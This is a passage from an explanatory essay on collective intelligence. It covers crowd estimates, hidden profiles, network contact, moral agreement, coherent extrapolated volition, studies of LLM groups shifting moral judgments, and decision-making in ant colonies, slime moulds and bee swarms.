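The spread of estimates in the decentralised groups thus fell by almost half, yet the groups became more accurate. If members had averaged their estimates with equal influence, as in the DeGroot model, they would have moved towards the original mean and its error would have stayed the same. But people whose first estimates were more accurate revised them less, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's estimate was from those of their contacts. This gave the more accurate people more influence, even though nobody had identified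 them.

For example, suppose that when the group guesses the number of trees on the council's plot, Ben, the best guesser, sticks to 9, while Ana and Cleo each move halfway towards the average of the other two guesses. Ana moves from 6 to 9.75 and Cleo from 18 to 12.75. The mean falls from 11 to 10.5, which is closer to the true 10. In a centralised network, the hub's influence outweighs this effect. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. This fits Golub and Jackson's finding that a crowd is wise only if no member keeps a large share of the influence.

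The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lorenz and colleagues did find that the groups' error fell slightly, and Becker's simulations indicate that those groups were too small for a gain as large as the bigger networks' to show. The diversity identity also implies that if a group's estimates converge while its collective error stays the same, its average member must become more accurate. Becker cites a later reanalysis of the Zurich data that confirmed this. So contact helped the average student, even if it made the group less useful to an outsider looking for a realistic range.

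The gain for the group is less dependable. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals improved but the groups' averages did not. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. This may be because a few very high guesses can distort a group's ordinary mean. On Lorenz and colleagues' questions, they distorted it so much that a typical student's first estimate was closer to the truth than the mean nearly four times out of five. In such a group, following one randomly chosen hub would usually be better than converging on the mean.

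Contact is most dangerous when the crowd as a whole is biased towards a wrong answer. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people in such a crowd move towards the more common answers and cluster more tightly around the wrong one. It proposes making use of the people who resist this influence. That would work if they resist because they know more, as Becker's accurate guessers seem to have done, but not if they are just stubborn.

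### Many small conversations

People who talk can exchange reasons as well as numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight alone again.

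The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Answers to questions the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%, so a second try does not explain the improvement. None of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, reproduced the groups' accuracy. In a smaller laboratory version of the experiment, participants reported that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

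Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. Taking answers from separate groups therefore kept some of the diversity as well as the benefit of discussion. The average of the revised answers from five people, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent answers, so the advantage came from combining answers from several conversations.

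Dividing people into groups without discussion would not have helped. If 15 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, a direct majority vote is right 79% of the time. If they split into three groups of five and each group casts one vote for its majority's choice, the result is right only 76% of the time, because a group's vote counts the same whether its members split 3–2 or 5–0. Discussion has to improve accuracy enough to outweigh this loss.

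The study tested factual questions with one-minute discussions, and longer discussions could bring back the pressures behind groupthink. Still, it suggests a practical design for a linked collective, in which members talk freely in small clusters, the clusters stay apart, and the collective combines their answers at the end.

People may also benefit more from debate than some AI systems do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges choosing between two competing statements corrected their judgments through debate, whereas weaker models did not. The paper also cites research by Baccini and colleagues in which small groups were more likely than large ones to find the truth. This can happen, for example, with the misleading questions above, which a small group may get right by luck.

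### The facts that nobody mentions

Discussion helps less if people leave out the facts that matter. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups, every member read all the information. In others, the researchers divided it up so that each member saw a misleading selection. In one version, the selection made B look best:

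| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| What each member read | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Each member knew a different two of A's eight good points, so the group knew all eight. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see the best choice only when they pool what they know.

When everyone had all the information, 83% of groups chose A, the better option. When the researchers divided the information among the members, only 18% did, even though the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. In the version above, discussion raised individual members' support for B from 61% to 75%.

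Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Stasser and Titus argue that people are also more likely to recall and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, add that members may have too much to remember.

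Groups of AI agents fail in much the same way. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 language models on 65 hidden profiles. In one, agents had to choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All of them knew that a mudslide had blocked the walking trails to the hill, but only one knew that a dam upstream was about to release water, which would threaten the bridge to another refuge. On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people:

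| Share of correct answers | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Divided information, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Divided information, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Full information from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Across all tasks and models, groups with divided information were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the information. The agents could use a fact once somebody had mentioned it, but they did not ask what others might know, and they settled too early on the answer the shared facts suggested. Larger groups did worse. These models are now well behind the best available, but neither a model's size nor its accuracy alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. Simple communication rules helped considerably. *Consilience* (2026) also treats the failure as one that human and AI groups share.

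These results favour closer connection, as long as it carries evidence. Minds that could search one another's memories would not depend on somebody deciding to mention the dam. But they would still need a reason to search, and a collective that already seems to agree may not see one. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the hypothesis that groups overlook fewer facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. If so, groups may be especially likely to overlook facts when they consider questions of value, because members often doubt that such questions have a correct answer.

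### Does diversity beat ability?

Some problems require a group to find a good solution instead of estimating a number. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a group of diverse problem solvers can outperform a group of the best ones at such problems. In their simulation, agents look for the highest point on a ring of 2,000 points with random heights. Each agent has its own three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the points that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher one, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a group, another agent then continues from where the last one stopped.

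Groups of ten randomly chosen agents scored slightly higher, on average, than groups of the ten agents that did best alone. The best agents tended to use similar steps, so they often got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that seemed to make the lesson general. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that its conclusion follows almost trivially from its assumptions. The theorem assumes that even the best kind of agent sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever one kind gets stuck short of the best solution, some other kind can make progress. The agents come from a very large pool that contains many copies of each kind. The top performers in the pool are all copies of the best kind, so they all get stuck at the same points. A large enough random group contains every kind, so by assumption it never gets stuck.

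The objection is convincing against the theorem, which compares a team of clones with a team that has every skill it needs. The theorem therefore gives little guidance on whether a hospital should hire its most capable surgeons. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity, which defenders of Hong and Page dispute. The simulation's result does depend on the type of problem. Patrick Grim and colleagues found in 2019 that teams of top performers can do better when the landscape is smoother, because skill on one problem then carries over to others.

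An AI collective, though, could realistically consist of copies of one model. Seventeen copies of the best available model, given the same information and instructions, would tend to get stuck in the same places. Adding a weaker model that approaches the problem differently could help more than adding an eighteenth copy.

### The value of losing touch for a while

Even a group that starts out diverse can lose its diversity too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger with simulated scientists. Suppose doctors are choosing between an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor uses whichever looks better so far and shares the results with contacts. If the first few trials of the new treatment go badly by chance, and everyone hears about them, all the doctors may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

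In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected doctors took longer to agree but more often settled on the better treatment, because some of them hadn't yet heard about its early poor results and kept trying it. In 2010 he called this benefit "transient diversity". The disagreement has to last long enough to produce good evidence and then end, or some patients will keep receiving the worse treatment. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that the advantage appears only when the problem is hard, for instance when the two treatments are almost equally good. On easier problems, more contact brings agreement sooner without making doctors less likely to choose the better treatment.

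Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested a similar idea on people. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 attempts at each map. Some participants saw their partners' latest routes on every attempt, some on every third attempt, and some never.

| Contact | Groups found the shortest route | Different routes per group |
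|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% of the time | 21.4 |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 |

The difference between occasional contact and none could be due to chance, but the groups with occasional contact also had better average routes than isolated people did, matching the groups in constant contact. Time apart led members to different routes, and contact then let them borrow from one another. Even the person with the best route in the group improved more in rounds with contact, probably because a worse route can still contain a good stretch that the best one lacks.

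The researchers then repeated the experiment with a button that let participants reload their own best route so far. People tried far fewer new routes, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. All three kinds of group found the shortest route about 38% to 39% of the time. A collective whose members share a perfect memory might have the same problem. Disconnecting them for a while would help little if they all spent that time making small changes to the best answer they already had.

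## Can a crowd be wise about values as well as facts?

Crowds can be accurate only about questions whose right answer doesn't depend on what the crowd thinks. There are 10 trees on the council's plot even if everyone guesses 11. In *Collective Wisdom*, List calls finding such answers the "correspondence challenge", because the answers must correspond to the facts. It is less clear whether "is it wrong to hurt the crab?" has an answer of this kind. Philosophers disagree about that, and the value of moral agreement among connected minds depends on which philosophers are right.

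Anita Keshmirian and Sofia Bonicalzi, in *Making Moral Decisions and Judgments Together*, argue that people treat moral questions partly like sums, which have a correct answer, and partly like beauty contests, which don't. They cite research in which people were more inclined to think that moral questions have objective answers when the rest of their group shared their views. Members of a like-minded collective may therefore believe they have found an objective answer when they have only agreed with each other.

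### If there are moral facts

Moral realists, such as David Enoch in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), hold that some things, such as slavery, are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a crowd can be right or wrong about values, and Condorcet's jury theorem applies whenever its conditions hold. Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* uses versions of the theorem to argue that at least some votes identify the policy that would best promote the public good. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann defend a similar view in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), and stress that voters need to be only slightly better than random.

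Much depends on the assumption that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose ten people independently judge that the experiment on the crab is wrong, and the odds were even beforehand. If each of them is right 60% of the time, their agreement makes the odds $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, that they are right. If each is right only 40% of the time, the same agreement makes it 58 to 1 that they are mistaken. David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that shared prejudices such as racism could make voters less accurate than a coin toss. Goodin and Spiekermann reply that giving everyone the vote brings in more varied people and so weakens such biases, but this works only if the newcomers don't share them.

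Galton could check the crowd's guesses by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check a crowd's moral answers. The votes alone don't show whether the voters are competent either. A 60–40 result is equally likely whether each voter is right 60% of the time and the majority is right, or each voter is right 40% of the time and the majority is wrong. Anyone who infers competence from the result must already have an opinion about the voters or the question.

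Independence is at least as hard to secure. Hill and Garner (2021), in *Virtue signalling and the Condorcet Jury theorem*, doubt that agreement among people who display their moral views in public is good evidence for those views, because people conform a great deal in such settings. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a more general tension between independence and competence. Voters are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences them all, such as a shared upbringing. But that upbringing may have misled them, and then they are no longer more likely to be right than wrong.

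Another objection is that democracies disagree. A parliament with 600 independent members who are each right 55% of the time would be right more than 99% of the time, so two such parliaments would rarely reach opposite conclusions. Real parliaments often do, for example on euthanasia, drugs and welfare spending. Realists can reply that the right policy depends on a country's circumstances. That probably explains some of the differences in economic policy, but it is hard to believe that it explains them all. If British and American legislators swapped seats and came to know their new countries well, they would surely still change many laws.

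Realists can also point out that democracies have moved closer together on some questions, such as same-sex marriage. But many have also moved towards tighter limits on asylum, and few people think both trends are moral progress. Countries also copy one another, so their agreement may not be independent. If realism is true, the best evidence for it would be agreement between societies that had never been in contact, which a single connected collective cannot provide.

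Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that the theorem might work even without realism, if the correct policy is the one that the community's own norms support or that most people favour. Legislators can find that out from opinion polls. But voters may not be trying to identify that policy. Suppose 40% of residents want the car park for themselves, while 80% think it would be best for the town. If half the residents vote for what they want and half for what they think best, and both halves have the same mix of views, the car park gets $20 + 40 = 60\%$, although most residents don't want it for themselves. Jonathan Wolff called this the mixed-motivation problem in 1994.

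### If moral truth depends on ideal reflection

Other philosophers think that moral truth depends on what people would accept under ideal conditions. Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do whatever they would all want done if they were fully rational. Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion where only the better argument carries weight.

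So how a collective comes to agree matters more than whether it agrees. The council's consensus of 0.625 has no special standing, because it depended on who happened to speak to whom. The same goes for agreement among Xu's language models, which sometimes adopted a partner's priority without detecting the change. A Deliberative Poll, which has balanced briefings and moderators, comes closer to the ideal.

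Ideal reflection may not lead everyone to the same values. Allan Gibbard imagines a perfectly consistent and well-informed Caligula who values torturing people for its own sake. Sharon Street accepts that such a person would be making no mistake by his own standards, because what people have reason to do depends on the values they start from. If she is right, more reflection could make two members of a collective each more coherent without reducing their disagreement.

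### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used ideal reflection to propose what a superintelligent AI should do. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests that the AI should first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It should then act on those wishes where they converge. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presents this as an alternative to programming a particular moral theory into the AI.

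In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not get him the diamond he wants. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also wishes he were free of hatred, and without it he would be horrified by the murder. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

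"Coherent" here refers to agreement between people, not to freedom from contradiction. Yudkowsky has separate names for what can go wrong within one person's extrapolated wishes:

- Muddle: the wishes contradict one another. Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- Spread: nobody can predict what he would want. There might be a 30% chance that he would want a banana tomorrow.
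- Distance: the wish would be hard to explain to Fred as he is now.

Under the proposal, a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, and preventing something takes less agreement than steering everyone towards a specific future. These rules require the AI to compare the strength of different people's wishes, so they raise the same problem as the weights in Harsanyi's sum.

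They also require the AI to predict how people would influence one another. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate each person in isolation, because contact is part of how people become better. But contact can produce very different results from the same start, as it did when eight groups of listeners made different songs into hits. If simulated centuries of moral debate varied as much, the AI would find a wide range of outcomes instead of one answer. Yudkowsky lets it ignore some influences, such as trashy television, but the choice of which to ignore could determine the outcome.

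The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values may not converge as one of the main problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a system. Yudkowsky does not assume they will converge on everything. He says the AI should leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have yet to make, and the attempt should fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate at all. This is a good answer to the worry that the AI would impose one faction's values on everyone, but it may leave the AI with little to do. People's improved selves might all oppose the destruction of the Earth and still disagree about crabs, and a collective that acts only on wide agreement can end up in the "suspended animation" that List and Pettit describe.

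### If values express attitudes

A. J. Ayer argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that someone who calls stealing wrong expresses disapproval and states nothing that could be true or false. If he was right, the formula for a crowd's squared error doesn't apply to values, because it compares every guess with a truth $\theta$. Of the formula's terms, only the diversity of the members' views can be measured without $\theta$. Contact between members usually reduces that diversity, but this makes the crowd neither more nor less accurate when there is no truth to compare its views with.

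Whether agreement reached by averaging is a gain or a loss depends on what else a person values. People who care most about peace may welcome it, while those who agree with John Stuart Mill that societies learn from different "experiments in living" will regret it. If averaging makes the one opponent of slavery give way to the other 99 people, followers of Ayer can still condemn the outcome, but they are expressing their own opposition to slavery, not reporting an error in the group's reasoning.

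Contact can still correct the factual beliefs behind people's attitudes. Charles Stevenson pointed out that moral disputes usually mix disagreements in belief with disagreements in attitude. Ana and Cleo disagree about the crab because they disagree about whether it feels pain, and a good crowd could help them with that question. Simon Blackburn, who also thinks moral judgments express attitudes, goes further and allows that moral views can be mistaken. For him, people who admit that their moral view may be wrong are roughly admitting that they might give it up if they were better informed or more sympathetic. This comes close to the standard of ideal reflection, except that what counts as an improvement depends on the speaker's attitudes.

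### People who judge dilemmas together

Psychologists have tested how deciding together changes moral judgments, mostly with dilemmas in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit more people. Utilitarians judge the act by its overall consequences, while deontologists think some rules hold even when breaking them would do more good.

In *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy had people judge such dilemmas privately, then in groups of four or five that had to agree, and then privately again. In one dilemma, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet to save a trade deal that will create 10,000 jobs. Groups that met face to face accepted such decisions more readily than their members did in private, before or after. The same shift appeared in a second experiment with online groups.

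In the second experiment, participants were also less anxious during and after the discussion, so the researchers suggest that being in a group makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. But lower anxiety cannot be the whole explanation, because members' private judgments did not change even though they were still less anxious afterwards. Members seem to have gone along with verdicts they did not personally accept, which would make the shift a change in the group's decisions rather than in its members' values.

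Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against a utilitarian shift. In ten dilemmas, participants rated how acceptable each of the two options was and how strongly morality required it. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required than individuals did, settling on what every member could accept. They also moved towards the majority's opinion, and this time the members' later private judgments changed.

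This could explain some of the earlier result. Keshmirian, Bahrami and Deroy asked only whether the utilitarian decision was acceptable, so a group that had become more permissive about everything would have looked more utilitarian.

### One shift, two explanations

Even a real shift can have better or worse causes. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, describe a model that separates them. It uses four versions of each dilemma, in which the act does either more good or more harm overall, and a moral rule either forbids or requires it. The model assumes that people decide by the consequences with probability $C$. If they don't, they follow the rule with probability $N$, and if they do neither, they choose not to act with probability $I$. When the rule forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance that they choose it is

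$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I).$$

When the forbidden act would do more harm than good, only the second term remains. Some invented numbers show why the difference matters:

| | $C$ | $N$ | $I$ | Breaks the rule when that does more good | Breaks it when that does more harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 15% |
| Group that cares more about consequences | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 70% | 10% |
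| Group that ignores the rule | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 70% | 30% |

The two groups look equally utilitarian in the classic dilemmas, but the group that ignores the rule does pointless harm three times as often as the other. Rokosz, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, applied the model to people and found the more reassuring pattern. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals were, but did not differ from them in respect for rules or reluctance to act.

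A utilitarian would call that an improvement, but someone who thinks it is wrong to kill one person to save five would not, and the experiment cannot settle which of them is right. We also cannot assume that groups differ from individuals simply because they think harder. *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that reflecting on reasons strengthened people's concern for rules, which is not the change that Rokosz and colleagues found in groups.

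### Copies of a language model

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, ran a similar test on six language models. Two or three copies of one model discussed a dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to seek a consensus, and then each privately gave a rating from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The researchers compared these ratings with those of copies that had judged alone.

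Groups were more accepting than models alone of harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to their death to save five others, with the odds of a higher rating about 1.8 times as large. Ratings did not change significantly for indirect harm, such as flipping a switch. Gemma 3 shifted most, with odds about 5 times as large, and GPT-4.1 shifted least, with a clear effect only in groups of three. However, in a separate set of dilemmas where the harm came from failing to act, groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 became less accepting.

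The causes also differed between models. In five of the six, groups agreed more strongly than single copies with statements that endorse harming some people for the greater good. The paper reports that groups were also more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but in its results for individual models, impartiality fell in three and showed no clear change in the others. Greater readiness to do harm is therefore better supported as an explanation than greater impartiality.

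One printed discussion shows how far such a group can move from its members' opening views. Two copies consider a parent in wartime who must hand over one child to a murderous doctor or lose both. They start with scores of 2 and 3. By the end both give 6, and one of them gives 7 in private. If they had only averaged their views, their scores would have stayed between 2 and 3.

The copies knew from the start that giving up one child saves the other, which is why a utilitarian might welcome the final scores. From the fifth turn on, almost the only new argument is that people can grow through such an experience, and the copies repeatedly cite each other's higher scores as grounds for raising their own.

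## Do animal colonies and human groups have coherent preferences?

Ant colonies, bee swarms and committees make choices, so researchers can check whether those choices are consistent. One common check uses a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. Suppose a council picks a library over a park. Someone then proposes a second park, smaller and muddier than the first. Nobody wants the second park, but it makes the first look better, and the council now picks the first park. No single ranking explains both choices, even though they don't form a cycle.

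Decoy options sway the choices of individual people, hummingbirds and honeybees. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* also reports that worker honeybees can have intransitive preferences among artificial flowers that differ in length and sweetness. One might expect a colony of such animals to be at least as inconsistent.

### Ants that choose a nest without comparing nests

*Temnothorax* ants live in colonies small enough to fit inside a nutshell. When their nest breaks, scouts look for a new one. A scout that accepts a site walks back and leads another ant to it, and the newcomer judges the site for itself before recruiting others. Once the number of ants at a site passes a threshold, called a quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them, which is much faster.

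Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes a 2009 experiment in which Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt gave 26 ant colonies a choice between two nests. One was dark inside, which ants like, but had a wide entrance that is hard to defend. The other had a small entrance but was bright inside. The colonies split roughly equally between the two. Edwards and Pratt then added decoys, which were worse versions of these nests, such as one like the bright nest but even brighter. The decoys had no effect on the colonies' choices.

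*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) describes an experiment that gave a similar choice to whole ant colonies and to ants on their own. A decoy made the lone ants switch their preference between the two main nests but did not change the colonies' preferences, so the colonies were more consistent than their members.

The proposed reason is that most ants in a colony visit only one of the nests, so they have nothing to compare it with. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, show that colonies can choose well even if each scout either accepts a site or keeps searching, without ever comparing two sites. Suppose scouts visit sites at random and accept the dark nest, the bright nest and the decoy with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$ on each visit. The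 chance that a scout ends up at the dark nest is

$$\frac{a}{a+b+c}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4 and there is no decoy, half the scouts choose each nest. A decoy with $c = 0.1$ attracts 11% of the scouts and leaves 44% for each of the other two nests. It takes scouts from both equally, so it cannot make one more popular than the other.

Both experiments tested the effect of decoys, not whether preferences form cycles. But if scouts follow this rule, a colony's preferences should also be transitive, because each nest has one acceptance probability regardless of the alternatives.

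A lone ant choosing between nests has to inspect them itself, and it seems to remember and compare them. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, found that lone ants took longer to choose between two nests than to move into a single one, while colonies took less time. A colony's choice works like a race between nests, and adding a nest tends to make the first finish come sooner. Sasaki and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which the number of nests rose from one good and one poor to four of each. Lone ants then chose almost at random, but colonies did as well as before. The researchers caution that workers rarely make such decisions alone in nature, so there has been little selection for doing it well.

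These results are compatible with the experiments on hidden profiles, in which groups chose badly because their members failed to pool what they knew. A single ant can judge a whole nest, but no student in those experiments had read all the facts about any candidate. Keeping members apart makes sense if each can assess a complete option on a fixed scale. A link that showed every nest to every ant could make the whole colony as easy to sway as a lone ant.

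Changes in a nest's quality over time can influence a colony's choice. In *Does the history of option quality affect nest site choice*, researchers changed the light inside two nests, and more colonies chose the worse nest that was improving than the better nest that was deteriorating. Experience can also change a colony's priorities. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment with 54 colonies. Some had to choose between nests that differed only in entrance size, and the rest between nests that differed only in light. Afterwards, the colonies gave more weight to whichever feature had helped them tell nests apart. This need not count as instability, since the colonies had learned which feature was useful.

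### A single cell that a decoy can sway

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is far more tightly coupled than an ant colony. It is one giant, brainless cell with millions of nuclei, and it can cover more than 900 square centimetres (Beekman and Latty, 2015, *Brainless but Multi-Headed*). Each part of the cell pulses, faster near food and more slowly near bright light, which harms the cell. Each part's rhythm also affects its neighbours' rhythms, and the cell flows towards the parts that attract it most. A piece cut from a slime mould organises itself into an independent one within minutes (Reid, 2023, *Thoughts from the forest floor*), so one can see the whole cell as a collective whose members have merged.

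In an experiment described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman offered slime moulds a choice between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal under bright light. The slime moulds chose each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a third option, 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is worse than the 3%. Few slime moulds chose it, but now about 80% chose the 3% oatmeal and 20% chose the 5%.

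When the slime moulds chose between two options at a time, their preferences formed a consistent ranking, with no cycles, but adding a decoy changed those preferences. This change may not be a mistake. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that eats as much as possible over time can have cyclic preferences and be swayed by decoys, because the food available now can indicate what it will find later.

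*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) attributes the contrast with ants to the strength of positive feedback, meaning how much each commitment to an option attracts further ones. Suppose 60 members have committed to one option and 40 to another. If newcomers split in proportion to these numbers, 60% join the leader and its share stays the same. If they split in proportion to the squares of these numbers, 3,600 to 1,600, 69% join the leader and its share grows. An early lead can then decide the outcome, even if the leading option is slightly worse.

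In Nicolis and colleagues' model, the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change which one wins even if no member compares the options. A strength that suits four options can do badly with two. Nicolis and colleagues argue that feedback is very strong in slime moulds, where food makes a connecting tube thicker and a thicker tube carries more flow. It is weak in *Temnothorax*, whose scouts recruit one ant at a time. With weak feedback, the best option always leads but may attract only a modest share of the members. The ants make up for this with the quorum, which turns a modest lead into a move by the whole colony.

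If this is right, tighter coupling makes a collective's preferences depend more on luck and on the list of options. But a single contrast between two species is weak evidence. A slime mould touches all the food sources before it chooses, while most ants see one nest, so the cause could be comparison instead of feedback. The results from the lone ants also suggest this, because decoys swayed them without nestmates to provide feedback. Reid also thinks slime moulds probably rely less on positive feedback than ants do when finding the shortest route through a maze.

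Those maze ants lay scent trails, which provide much stronger feedback than *Temnothorax* recruitment. When researchers gave Argentine ants a long path to food and added a shorter one after a trail had formed, most of the ants usually kept to the long path. This comparison is closer because both species are ants, and the result fits the claim that strong coupling locks in early choices. But the experiment didn't test decoys. A better one would vary the strength of recruitment within one species and then add the decoy.

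### How bees break a tie

A collective with weak feedback could also fail to decide. When a honeybee swarm needs a home, scouts advertise sites with waggle dances, and two good sites may attract equally many dancers. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011), in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, found that scouts break such ties by interrupting their rivals. A scout from one site follows a dancer for the other site for about three circuits, then gives a stop signal by butting her with its head and buzzing briefly. Bees that receive enough stop signals stop dancing.

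It matters whom the scouts interrupt. Suppose 30 bees dance for an oak and 20 for a chimney, and each possible pairing of a sender and a dancer has a 1% chance of silencing the dancer:

| | Dancers for the oak | Dancers for the chimney | Oak's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stop signals | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 |
| After bees interrupt only their rivals | 24 | 14 | 1.7 to 1 |
| After bees interrupt anyone | 15 | 10 | 1.5 to 1 |

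When bees interrupt only their rivals, each side loses six dancers. That is a larger share of the smaller side, so the larger side's relative lead grows each time. The relative lead does not change if bees interrupt everyone. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports the same pattern in the researchers' own model, which ended in deadlock if bees never butted one another or did so indiscriminately.

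The method works well for deciding between equally good homes, because it hardly matters which one the group picks. In a dispute about values, it would silence the smaller side without giving it a reason to change its mind, and that side might be smaller only by chance.

### Colonies whose members want the same thing

Bees and ants rarely have such disputes. Horna Lowell, Neumann and colleagues point out in *Personality of ant colonies* (2021) that workers are sterile in most ant species, so natural selection acts on the colony. A worker can usually pass on its genes only by helping the colony, and a safe nest is good for all its members. Scouts may disagree about which nest is best, mainly because they have seen different nests. Their problem is therefore closer to guessing the weight of an ox than to Condorcet's paradox, in which three members know all the options and want different things.

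A colony's choices may also be consistent without reflecting its members' preferences. In *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021), individual ants chose between a scent that always led to medium-strength sugar water and one that led equally often to weak or strong sugar water. Both options had the same average strength, but 91% of the ants chose the safe one. Earlier research had found that colonies of the same species were neutral about risk. This mismatch may be harmless in an ant colony, but in a parliament it would raise the question of whose attitude to risk should count.

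In *Uninformed individuals promote democratic consensus in animal groups* (2011), researchers trained fish to swim towards different targets and then put them together. A minority with a strong preference could lead the whole group to its target, but adding untrained fish returned control to the majority. The shoal's direction therefore depended on the number of untrained fish, even though the trained fish's preferences had not changed.

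### Are human groups more consistent than their members?

People in groups often want different things, and they usually see all the options. If the explanation for the ants is right, decoys should sway human groups more easily than they sway ant colonies. Jerel Slaughter, Jessica Bagger and Andrew Li reported in 2006 that decoys could sway groups choosing between job candidates.

On biases in general, Norbert Kerr, Robert MacCoun and Geoffrey Kramer reviewed the research in 1996 and concluded that groups are sometimes more biased than individuals and sometimes less. The result depends on how common a mistake is and how the group settles disagreements. For groups of three, the arithmetic looks like this:

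| Individuals who make the mistake | Groups that make it if the majority wins | Groups that make it if one correct member can convince the others |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 34% |
| 30% | 22% | 3% |

A well-known test of coherent beliefs describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) found that 58% of individuals made this mistake, compared with 26% of groups of three. The figure for groups would have been 62% if the majority had always won, and 20% if one correct member had always convinced the others. The actual figure was close to 20%, probably because the mistake is easy to see once somebody explains it.

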